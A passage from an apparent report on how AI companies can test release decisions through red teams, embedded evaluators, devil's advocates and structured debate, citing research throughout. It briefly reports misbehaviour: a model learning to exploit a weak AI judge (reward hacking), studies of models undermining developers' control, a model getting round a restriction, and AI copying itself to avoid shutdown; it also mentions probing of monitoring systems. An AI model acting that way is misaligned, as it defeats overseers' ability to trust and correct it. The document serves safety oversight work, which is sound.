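The organisers restored the sunken ships and restarted the exercise. They then restricted what Van Riper could do, for example by making him switch on air-defence radars so that American forces could destroy them. He stepped down as commander, complaining that the exercise had become scripted. The military later conceded in its report that the restrictions had predetermined the outcome.

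Restarting the game was defensible, because thousands of troops were waiting to carry out live exercises on a fixed schedule. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that two more weeks of experiments were better than stopping on the first day. The restrictions are harder to defend, because the exercise was supposed to show whether the new ideas would work against a capable enemy. Once the organisers limited what the enemy could do, an American victory was no longer evidence for those ideas.

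AI companies could make the same mistake in good faith. If a red team gets through a safeguard in the first hour, it makes sense to fix the flaw and let the team continue. But if the company then rules out that kind of attack as unrealistic, a clean result in the second week covers only the attacks still allowed. The decision-maker should see the first result, every later change to the rules and who asked for it. Red team leaders also need a way to report to someone above the executive who wants the launch, such as a board committee.

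### Outsiders who test the company's argument

An internal critic works for the people whose plan they are criticizing, so AI companies have started to bring in outsiders. Of these, the nonprofit METR has the longest public record of reviewing the companies' arguments as well as their models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low, but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

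METR later examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about AI that automates AI research. Reviewers for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of the report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. They found that a central claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Decision red teams are meant to find weaknesses like this, which attacking the model would not have revealed. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, which allowed for changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the report. The reviews came out in May, so they could influence only later decisions.

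METR also tests companies' internal defences. It reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint exercise. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions that the report identifies. But the terms varied between projects. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its write-up that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. OpenAI could therefore have stopped METR from publishing an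 unwelcome finding.

Pressure to give outside evaluators better access grew after the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught that incident, which happened much earlier in development. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

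Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports, but it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

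OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. The table compares Transluce's terms with METR's at each company.

| | METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 |
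|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One model, including a version without safeguards and its raw reasoning | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents, for six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Can the company block publication? | Yes, its approval was required | No | Not in general, but Transluce can't publish results about models used only internally |
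| Redaction | Part of the approval process | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can disclose about limits | METR disclosed the approval requirement | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether it mattered to the conclusions | Requests that OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, but their access is limited too. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees,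 and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but thinks the promise of employee-level access has not been met.

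In Klein's pre-mortem, the useful facts came from people who already knew them but had not spoken up. An assessor who can talk only to approved staff is less likely to meet such people, such as the engineer who saw the model get round a restriction.

Redaction has already limited what the public can learn from Anthropic's arrangement. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to disclose this removal, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

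The assessment still exposed a gap between what Anthropic had published and what it had written privately. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress, and readers of the public version could not have known how close the company was to that doubling.

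Redaction is less of a problem for the release decision, because the company's executives can read everything. One advantage of OpenAI's terms is that Transluce's complete findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can review release decisions, and Transluce can take complaints there directly. But neither company appears to have promised to delay a launch until its assessors have reported. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that assessors try to verify or refute specific safety claims by the developer. A company could then say in advance which claims must withstand assessment before it releases a model.

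Nobody has yet measured how many errors embedded assessors catch. A company could test this by planting a few errors, such as a test result from the wrong version of the model, in a copy of an old safety case and asking its assessors to review the copy. Shenoy's auditors missed many flaws in 90 minutes, so the result would also help the company decide how many assessors it needs and how long they should have before launch.

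## Assigned devil's advocates and people who really disagree

Outside assessors need contracts, access and weeks of work. A company can get criticism much sooner by assigning one of its own reviewers to argue against the launch, whatever that reviewer believes. Decades of experiments suggest that this practice, called devil's advocacy, improves on ordinary discussion. But people who really disagree seem to help more than people playing the part, and a company can't assign someone to disagree sincerely.

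### How the experiments work

Researchers have mostly studied devil's advocacy alongside dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason introduced to business planning in 1969. In a typical group experiment, four people read about a company with a strategic problem. Two write a recommendation and list its assumptions, and the other two challenge it. The pairs then argue and revise until all four can accept a plan. In the comparison groups, nobody has to challenge anything. The table applies each method to an invented case in which the first recommendation is to release a model publicly because a filter blocks misuse.

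| Method | What happens | In the release review |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | The second pair criticises the plan and its assumptions, without proposing another | They object that the tests left out attackers who try a thousand times |
| Dialectical inquiry | The second pair assumes the opposite and builds a full counter-plan | They assume attackers will beat the filter within a week, and propose access for vetted users only |
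| Consensus | All four discuss the case until they agree | They talk through the filter's results and settle on a plan |

Other experiments test individuals. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), some participants received only a staff expert's analysis and proposal, while others received a devil's advocate or dialectical version, on paper or on video. They then wrote their own recommendations. An unchallenged proposal is probably a weaker baseline than a four-person discussion, so a technique that outperforms the proposal may not outperform the discussion.

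### Better recommendations that people like less

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared groups that used devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. The first two methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

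Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, made the same comparison with fast-rising middle managers, who used their method more than once. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus, and this time they did equally well. The managers who used them reported rethinking their own assumptions more, but accepted the final decision less. With practice, managers made better and faster decisions under all three methods. A company that reviews several models a year could build up that practice. If it used devil's advocacy only in a crisis, its staff would be slower and make worse decisions than if they had practised.

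Challenge might help a group improve on its average member's judgment. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations than their average member would have, while consensus groups did not. If reviewers reach a consensus no better than their average opinion, their discussion has produced agreement but done little to improve the decision.

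In these experiments, judges assessed quality by marking the groups' recommendations and assumptions, because a business case has no right answer to check against. A panel could give high marks to a careful argument for a launch that then goes badly. The experiments are therefore good evidence that challenge makes groups reason more thoroughly, but weaker evidence that it makes them right more often.

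By the late 1980s, researchers were disputing what the studies showed. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, pooled the studies' results statistically and reached different conclusions from an earlier review. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that he found in a second meta-analysis, the next year, that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not.

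The evidence is less clear on whether the critic should also offer an alternative. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert's proposal. But in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game, and those using dialectical inquiry were better placed for the long term and more satisfied.

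Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found the same split on a larger scale. Experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies of real organisations support dialectical inquiry. A case study can't show what the same managers would have decided without the technique. On the other hand, most of the experimental groups were students with no leader, and a release decision has a very powerful one. Neither body of evidence settles the matter for an AI company. A counter-plan does have one practical advantage, which is that the executive can choose a restricted launch instead of just accepting or rejecting the original plan. (The next section covers debates in which two sides argue before a judge.)

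### Acting the part

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that role-play is a poor substitute for dissent. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing one of three kinds of devil's advocate, and measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. People either didn't know what the advocate really thought, knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned position, or knew that the advocate agreed with it. The sincere dissenter was more effective than all three kinds of advocate. In an earlier study described in the paper, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

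The last of the three versions is a reason for a company not to make its best-known sceptic the official devil's advocate. People knew that this advocate believed the argument, yet the assignment alone seems to have weakened the argument's effect. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explained this by saying that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

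There is also a statistical reason to take sincere dissent more seriously. If an advocate has to object to every launch, the objection itself is no evidence that the model is dangerous, and only the arguments count. Suppose instead that a reviewer who is free to stay silent objects to 60% of dangerous launches and 10% of safe ones. Her objection is six times as likely when the model is dangerous, so even before she gives a reason, it should raise a 5% estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous to 24% (the odds go from 1:19 to 6:19). If a sincere reviewer objects to every launch, her objection alone is no evidence either.

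### What groups read and what they share

A group that agrees too early may also stop looking for evidence against its view. In 2002 Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member had preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers observed what more information the groups asked for. Real disagreement did more than an assigned advocate to stop groups from choosing mainly information that supported their preference.

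Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) summarised a series of experiments on this bias and reported that the assigned advocate did help. The bias was stronger when the group had a directive leader, when one elected representative made the decision, and when there was pressure to justify a decision that could turn out to be objectively wrong. A release decision has most of these features. A biased search might mean testing a filter a fifth time after it has passed four tests, without testing the customer accounts that are exempt from it.

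Sometimes a few members of a release review already know the evidence the group is missing. Suppose everyone at the review knows two reassuring facts about the model, and three reviewers each also know a different worrying one. Each of the three knows two facts in favour of release and one against, but together they know two in favour and three against. They will find this out only if all three speak. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups tend to miss it because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

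In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that when the relevant facts were split among members, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. The groups with an advocate also had more personal friction, which the researchers thought could make a decision harder to carry out. The improvement in decisions may shrink when the right answer is better hidden, because an advocate can argue only from the facts he or she has.

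Disagreement gives people a reason to share facts that only they have. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, found that groups whose members started with different preferences solved hidden profile problems more often, even when nobody had started with the right answer. So a dissenter can be useful without being correct. An executive who ignores a safety researcher because her last objection proved mistaken may lose most of the benefit of her dissent.

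### How the findings fit together

The two lines of research look contradictory mainly because they use different comparisons. Schweiger's teams found that assigned criticism worked better than no organised criticism, while Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt found that it worked worse than sincere disagreement. An assigned advocate is therefore a reasonable second choice when nobody disagrees, provided people don't take a weak performance by the advocate as proof that the plan is sound.

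Assigned devil's advocates and real disagreement also seem to work well together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had people decide repeatedly how to divide money between two options, first alone and then in groups of three. Escalation of commitment fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. One plausible reason is that the procedure gave the person who disagreed a chance to speak, though the experiment did not isolate this effect.

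Disagreement can also do harm. De Dreu and Weingart report that differing views before a discussion improve decisions, but that the benefit breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) pooled data from 78 articles on top managers who disagreed about their company's direction. It found that such disagreement damaged their relationships, disrupted the exchange of information and had a negative overall effect on organisations.

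This result is sobering because it comes from real executives, not students with a case study. But it may not apply to a single launch. The managers disagreed about their company's goals, which evidence can't settle, and some of the companies may have had disputes because they were already doing badly. Whether a filter works is a narrower question. People at an AI company can easily confuse it with a dispute about goals, since someone who doubts the filter may also think the company is moving too fast in general. A chair who keeps the discussion to this model and this filter is more likely to get the benefit seen in the experiments.

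### The Israeli unit whose job was to disagree

After the surprise attack of 1973, a commission of inquiry recommended a change that led Israel's military intelligence to set up a permanent devil's advocate unit to challenge its own assessments. The unit is known as Ipcha Mistabra, roughly "the opposite is more likely". The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures* reports that it has since shrunk to a handful of staff.

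Israeli intelligence did have warnings before Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, contrary to early assessments, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes. Some came from the IDF's devil's advocate unit. Its head warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He wrote twice to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. Yet the night before the attack, officers agreed that the chance of an attack in the coming hours was close to zero, Israel Hayom (2026) reports.

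Analysts who were not playing a role also failed to persuade their superiors. Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had observed a Hamas exercise that contained all the elements of the later attack. According to Lawfare, the unit warned in a report that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages. Hamas took 251. The IDA, a US defence research institute, quotes an email in which a sergeant in the unit warned senior officers that "the sword is coming". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

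The unit's head raised the right concern with the right people, but it didn't change their beliefs. Officers could easily have discounted him because objecting was his job, and the sergeant because of rank, although these reports don't establish that they did. A later military investigation found that intelligence staff had interpreted Hamas's unusual behaviour that night as an exercise or as preparation for an Israeli attack. They tried to find out more but never got a clear picture.

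One case can't show whether such units are worth having. This one is famous because the attack happened, and a fair assessment would also count any earlier warnings of attacks that didn't happen. The case does show that a permanent office with access to top leaders can give correct warnings, repeatedly and in writing, without any effect.

### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model has no career to protect, so it could raise objections that a junior employee would not. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a separate AI system that was right 66% of the time. A language model that argued against the group's majority had no significant effect on how well people used this advice. One that argued against the advice and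 answered people's replies helped them judge better when to rely on it. These groups performed best but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest.

So participants' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an advocate works, which weakens the evidence from the next two studies. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 48 people worked in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors expected to decide part of the junior's pay. A language model posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. With the model, people were more satisfied with the discussion and the outcome, but juniors did not feel significantly safer speaking up, and nobody independently assessed whether the decisions were better.

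Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried to protect the juniors further. In some groups, juniors could send the AI a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. This backfired because the juniors watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. Their average rating of psychological safety was 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 without any AI. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time. The AI's own counterarguments again raised juniors' satisfaction, but several averages match the 2025 results to two decimal places, so both papers probably report on the same groups and this is not a second confirmation.

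In a larger experiment, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups to choose a city to host a sporting event. The task, reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, was a hidden profile: it had a right answer, but members had to pool the information each had been given to identify it. A language model that encouraged everyone to contribute got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

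Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with 138 groups choosing whom to hire. Their model, which did not know the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when people agreed too fast. The best candidate was the unanimous choice of 56.5% of groups with the model, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. The effect of the devil's advocacy can't be separated from that of the other two kinds of help. Some of the gain may also come from greater agreement, since groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous, and a group counted as correct only if all three members voted correctly.

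The starting positions may help explain the different results. In the study by Alsobay and colleagues, everyone's information favoured the same wrong city. In the hiring experiment, each person's information favoured a different candidate, so the groups began with real disagreement, as Greitemeyer's more successful groups did. This is only a guess, because the experiments also used different models, group sizes and instructions.

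An AI company could, with little effort, have a model draft objections to a launch and list facts that only one reviewer has mentioned. It should not use the model under review, or a close relative, as the only critic, because that critic may share the blind spots that matter and the reviewers may still be deciding whether to trust it. A named person should also take up any objection worth pursuing, since people find it easy to ignore a machine.

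### Getting real disagreement into a release review

The probabilities that reviewers write down separately before they meet can also show who disagrees. Each reviewer should add what they would do and any relevant fact that others may not know. Suppose seven reviewers put the risk at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 15%. The average is 4%, below a break-even point of 5%, so a chair who looked only at the average would see a case for release. The meeting should start with the reviewer who said 15%. She may know something the others don't or have made a mistake, and a short conversation will often show which.

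If all the estimates are low and close together, the company should look further before concluding that nobody disagrees. It could start with people who have used the model internally and with outside assessors. AI companies have had dissenters, such as the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra, whose case a later section covers.

When no one disagrees with a decision, an assigned critic needs more than ten minutes at the end of a meeting. Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff decide what stock to buy and then spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, which they have to defend under questioning. She considers this about as close to real dissent as a procedure can get, though that is her judgment and not a trial result. If there is a dissenter, the company can still appoint a devil's advocate, but it should choose someone else, so that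 the dissenter keeps the credibility of speaking voluntarily and is no longer the only critic.

Dissenters also need protection from the people they contradict. In Lee's study, senior members had a say in the junior member's pay, and a head of product may have a say in a safety researcher's. The company can exclude the head of product from decisions about the researcher's pay and promotion, and give the researcher the same route to the board as a red team leader. Anonymity is less reliable because colleagues in a small team can often tell who wrote an objection. Juniors in Lee's study also felt worse when someone else voiced their objection for them, so dissenters should choose whether to be named.

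Finally, the decision-maker should answer each serious objection in writing before the launch. They should either change the plan or explain why the objection is wrong and what evidence would change their mind. None of these experiments tested this rule. The case for it comes from Israel, where senior officials could receive a written warning and carry on as before. If an executive writes "we think the model failed that test because of a software bug", someone can fix the bug and run the test again. The dissenter should see the reply and be able to add a note if it answers a different objection from the one she made, but she should not have a veto.

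## Arguing both sides in front of a decision-maker

An executive who has to answer a dissenter's objection may know much less about the model than either the dissenter or the launch team. In a structured debate, two well-informed sides argue in front of the executive under fixed rules. The debate is meant to inform the executive, so the two sides never have to agree, unlike the groups in the experiments on assigned dissent, which had to settle on one plan.

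### A format for a release debate

One side defends the safety case and the other attacks it. Both need the same evidence and enough time to study it, so the company has to free the attackers from other work well in advance. The debate could run as follows:

1. The decision-maker reads the safety case and writes down the probability that the release would cause serious harm.
2. Each side submits an argument of at most 500 words without seeing the other's, and marks its strongest point. The attackers may concede any claim they find sound.
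3. Each side answers the other's strongest point before anything else. If the attackers' main point is that criminals could spread a task over many accounts, the defenders can't spend their reply on a weaker complaint about untested languages.
4. The decision-maker asks questions, then picks the disputed claim that matters most. Someone outside both teams checks it against the raw results.
5. The decision-maker writes down a second probability and what changed it, and then decides.

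Comparing the two probabilities shows whether the debate changed the judge's beliefs. If the estimate never changes over many debates, either the safety cases are very good or the judge is ignoring the arguments.

No company appears to have published a test of this format. The closest evidence comes from AI research, where the debaters are usually AI systems.

### Two advisers or one

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The idea depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions.

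In early experiments, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller and less consistent gains when nothing was hidden. A release decision is probably closer to the hidden-text case, since an executive has access to thousands of test transcripts but won't have time to read them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

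Three more recent experiments used human judges. The table shows how often they were right at the end.

| Experiment | How often the single adviser was right | Judges who heard both sides | Judges with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, claims about COVID-19 | 50% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | 50% | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Recchia and colleagues, law, medicine and an invented language | 75% | 73% | 69% |

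The clearest result is from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Debate made people's confidence more realistic, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 for a single adviser (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than people did with a single adviser.

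In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics that few people know well and made sure that about half the judges began with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not help. The gain is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is only 53 right answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than chance. Debate may have weakened false beliefs without much helping people identify the truth.

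In both studies, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Real advisers are usually better than that, so Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested an older OpenAI model that was right on 75% of the questions. All 192 participants talked to the model, and some first read arguments for both answers. Reading both sides made no significant difference to overall accuracy, and it made Brier scores worse (0.376, against 0.329 without the arguments). Neither group was more accurate than the model alone.

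In Rahman's results, judges with a single adviser were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If those rates held, debate would lose its advantage once the adviser was right about 70% of the time, because judges would then be right 70% of the time, as they were with debate.

Debating releases may still be worthwhile even though most launch teams are right that their model is safe, because a launch team argues for release whether the model is safe or not. If 95% of models are safe, an executive who always agrees with the team will be right 95% of the time and will still release every dangerous one. It is therefore more useful to look at how judges do when the adviser is wrong.

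Hearing both sides helped when the advice was wrong. Recchia's participants were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong if they had read both arguments. In Rahman's study, a single adviser talked judges with mainstream views out of a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Some of this protection may come from general scepticism, which would also hold back safe models. Recchia's participants moved less towards the model's answer after reading both sides, and the study did not show that they had become better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

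The earlier figures assume that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and that releasing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as stopping a safe one. If we ignore staff time, a debate is then worth holding if it stops a larger share of dangerous models than of safe ones.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to measuring that trade-off, though with AI judges. One model attempted a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second model acted as critic and could agree or object, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic clearly improved the verdicts. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

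In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge largely stopped checking for itself. One judge had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. An executive could easily do the same, summarising what each side said and choosing the middle without checking either. The fourth step in the release debate, the outside check, is meant to prevent this. Checking one important claim is more realistic than auditing everything, given how many flaws Shenoy's auditors missed in 90 minutes.

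Rebuttals made almost no difference in these experiments, where verdicts with and without them matched 94% to 99% of the time. They may matter more in a company, where the attackers could be relying on an old test result that the defenders can correct in a sentence. But if time is short, the company should cut the rebuttals and keep the independent critique.

A critic may become more valuable when the same people have to persuade the same judge repeatedly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained it to act as an opposing critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's best accuracy was slightly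 higher (74.7% against 72.6%). By analogy, a launch team that presents to one executive several times a year will learn which claims persuade that executive, whether or not they are true.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also removed some useful detail.

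People can also be influenced in this way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. A manipulative style of argument moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. Ordinary rhetoric probably has a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Still, a release debate should be mostly in writing, with equal word limits, to reduce the better speaker's advantage.

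Having several judges may help if they don't have to agree. When Carro and colleagues combined the independent votes of people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose to 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Discussion after a debate left accuracy almost unchanged (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Each member of a safety committee should therefore write down their probabilities straight after the debate, and the executive should see them all.

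### Experts who argued about AI risk

Debaters themselves seldom change their minds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on threats such as AI and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They had several stages of discussion, with rewards for writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts, but the two groups still ended far apart.

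The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive method with 22 people, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven, mostly superforecasters, were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the worried group a median of 31.

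| Median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report a little more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

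A judge can't easily settle such a dispute by comparing the two sides' track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw.

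The collaboration was more useful for locating the disagreement. Participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would shift their views. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research, so evidence that would persuade one side would often have little effect on the other.

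*Why They Disagree*, a 2025 working paper from the business school INSEAD, similarly traces disputes about existential risk to different beliefs about causes rather than different values. Beliefs about causes are at least open to evidence, but evidence on AI's long-term effects could take decades to arrive.

Disputes about a release are often easier to test. Suppose one reviewer puts the risk of a launch at 2% and another at 20%, and they find through debate that they mainly disagree about whether skilled attackers could break a filter within a week. The first reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance of this. She would raise her estimate of the launch risk to 21% if it happened and lower it to 1% if it didn't. The second thinks there is a 75% chance, and would move to 26% if it happened and 2% if it didn't.

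The company can spend a week attacking the filter. If the filter breaks, both reviewers' estimates will be above 20% and they will want to hold the model back. If it survives, both estimates will be at 2% or below and they will want to release it. The debate changed neither reviewer's estimate, but it identified a test that would. Before the debate ends, the judge should ask each side what result would change its mind and whether the company could get that result before launch.

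### Recording what would defeat the safety case

A debate at the end of a review may come too late to correct how staff gathered the evidence. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft, which a later section covers, is a well-known example.

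Many safety engineers accept the criticism but want to keep safety cases. They respond by recording defeaters, which are specific doubts that would make the argument fail if true. A defeater can be a doubt about the claim itself, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The table gives invented examples for the claim that a filter stops novices from getting help with biological weapons.

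| Defeater | What it attacks | How to resolve it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user reports getting such help from an ordinary account | The claim | Try to reproduce the report | Resolved: the user had an older model |
| Staff tested the filter on an earlier version of the model | The evidence | Repeat the test on the release version | Resolved: the result was the same |
| The filter checks one request at a time, and a novice could split the task into harmless-looking parts | The step from the evidence to the claim | Have testers try it for a week | Open |

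A safety case that mentioned only the filter's high score would have left out the third doubt. The table shows the decision-maker that the argument has a gap and how long it would take to investigate. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework already requires something similar for risks that staff judge acceptable.

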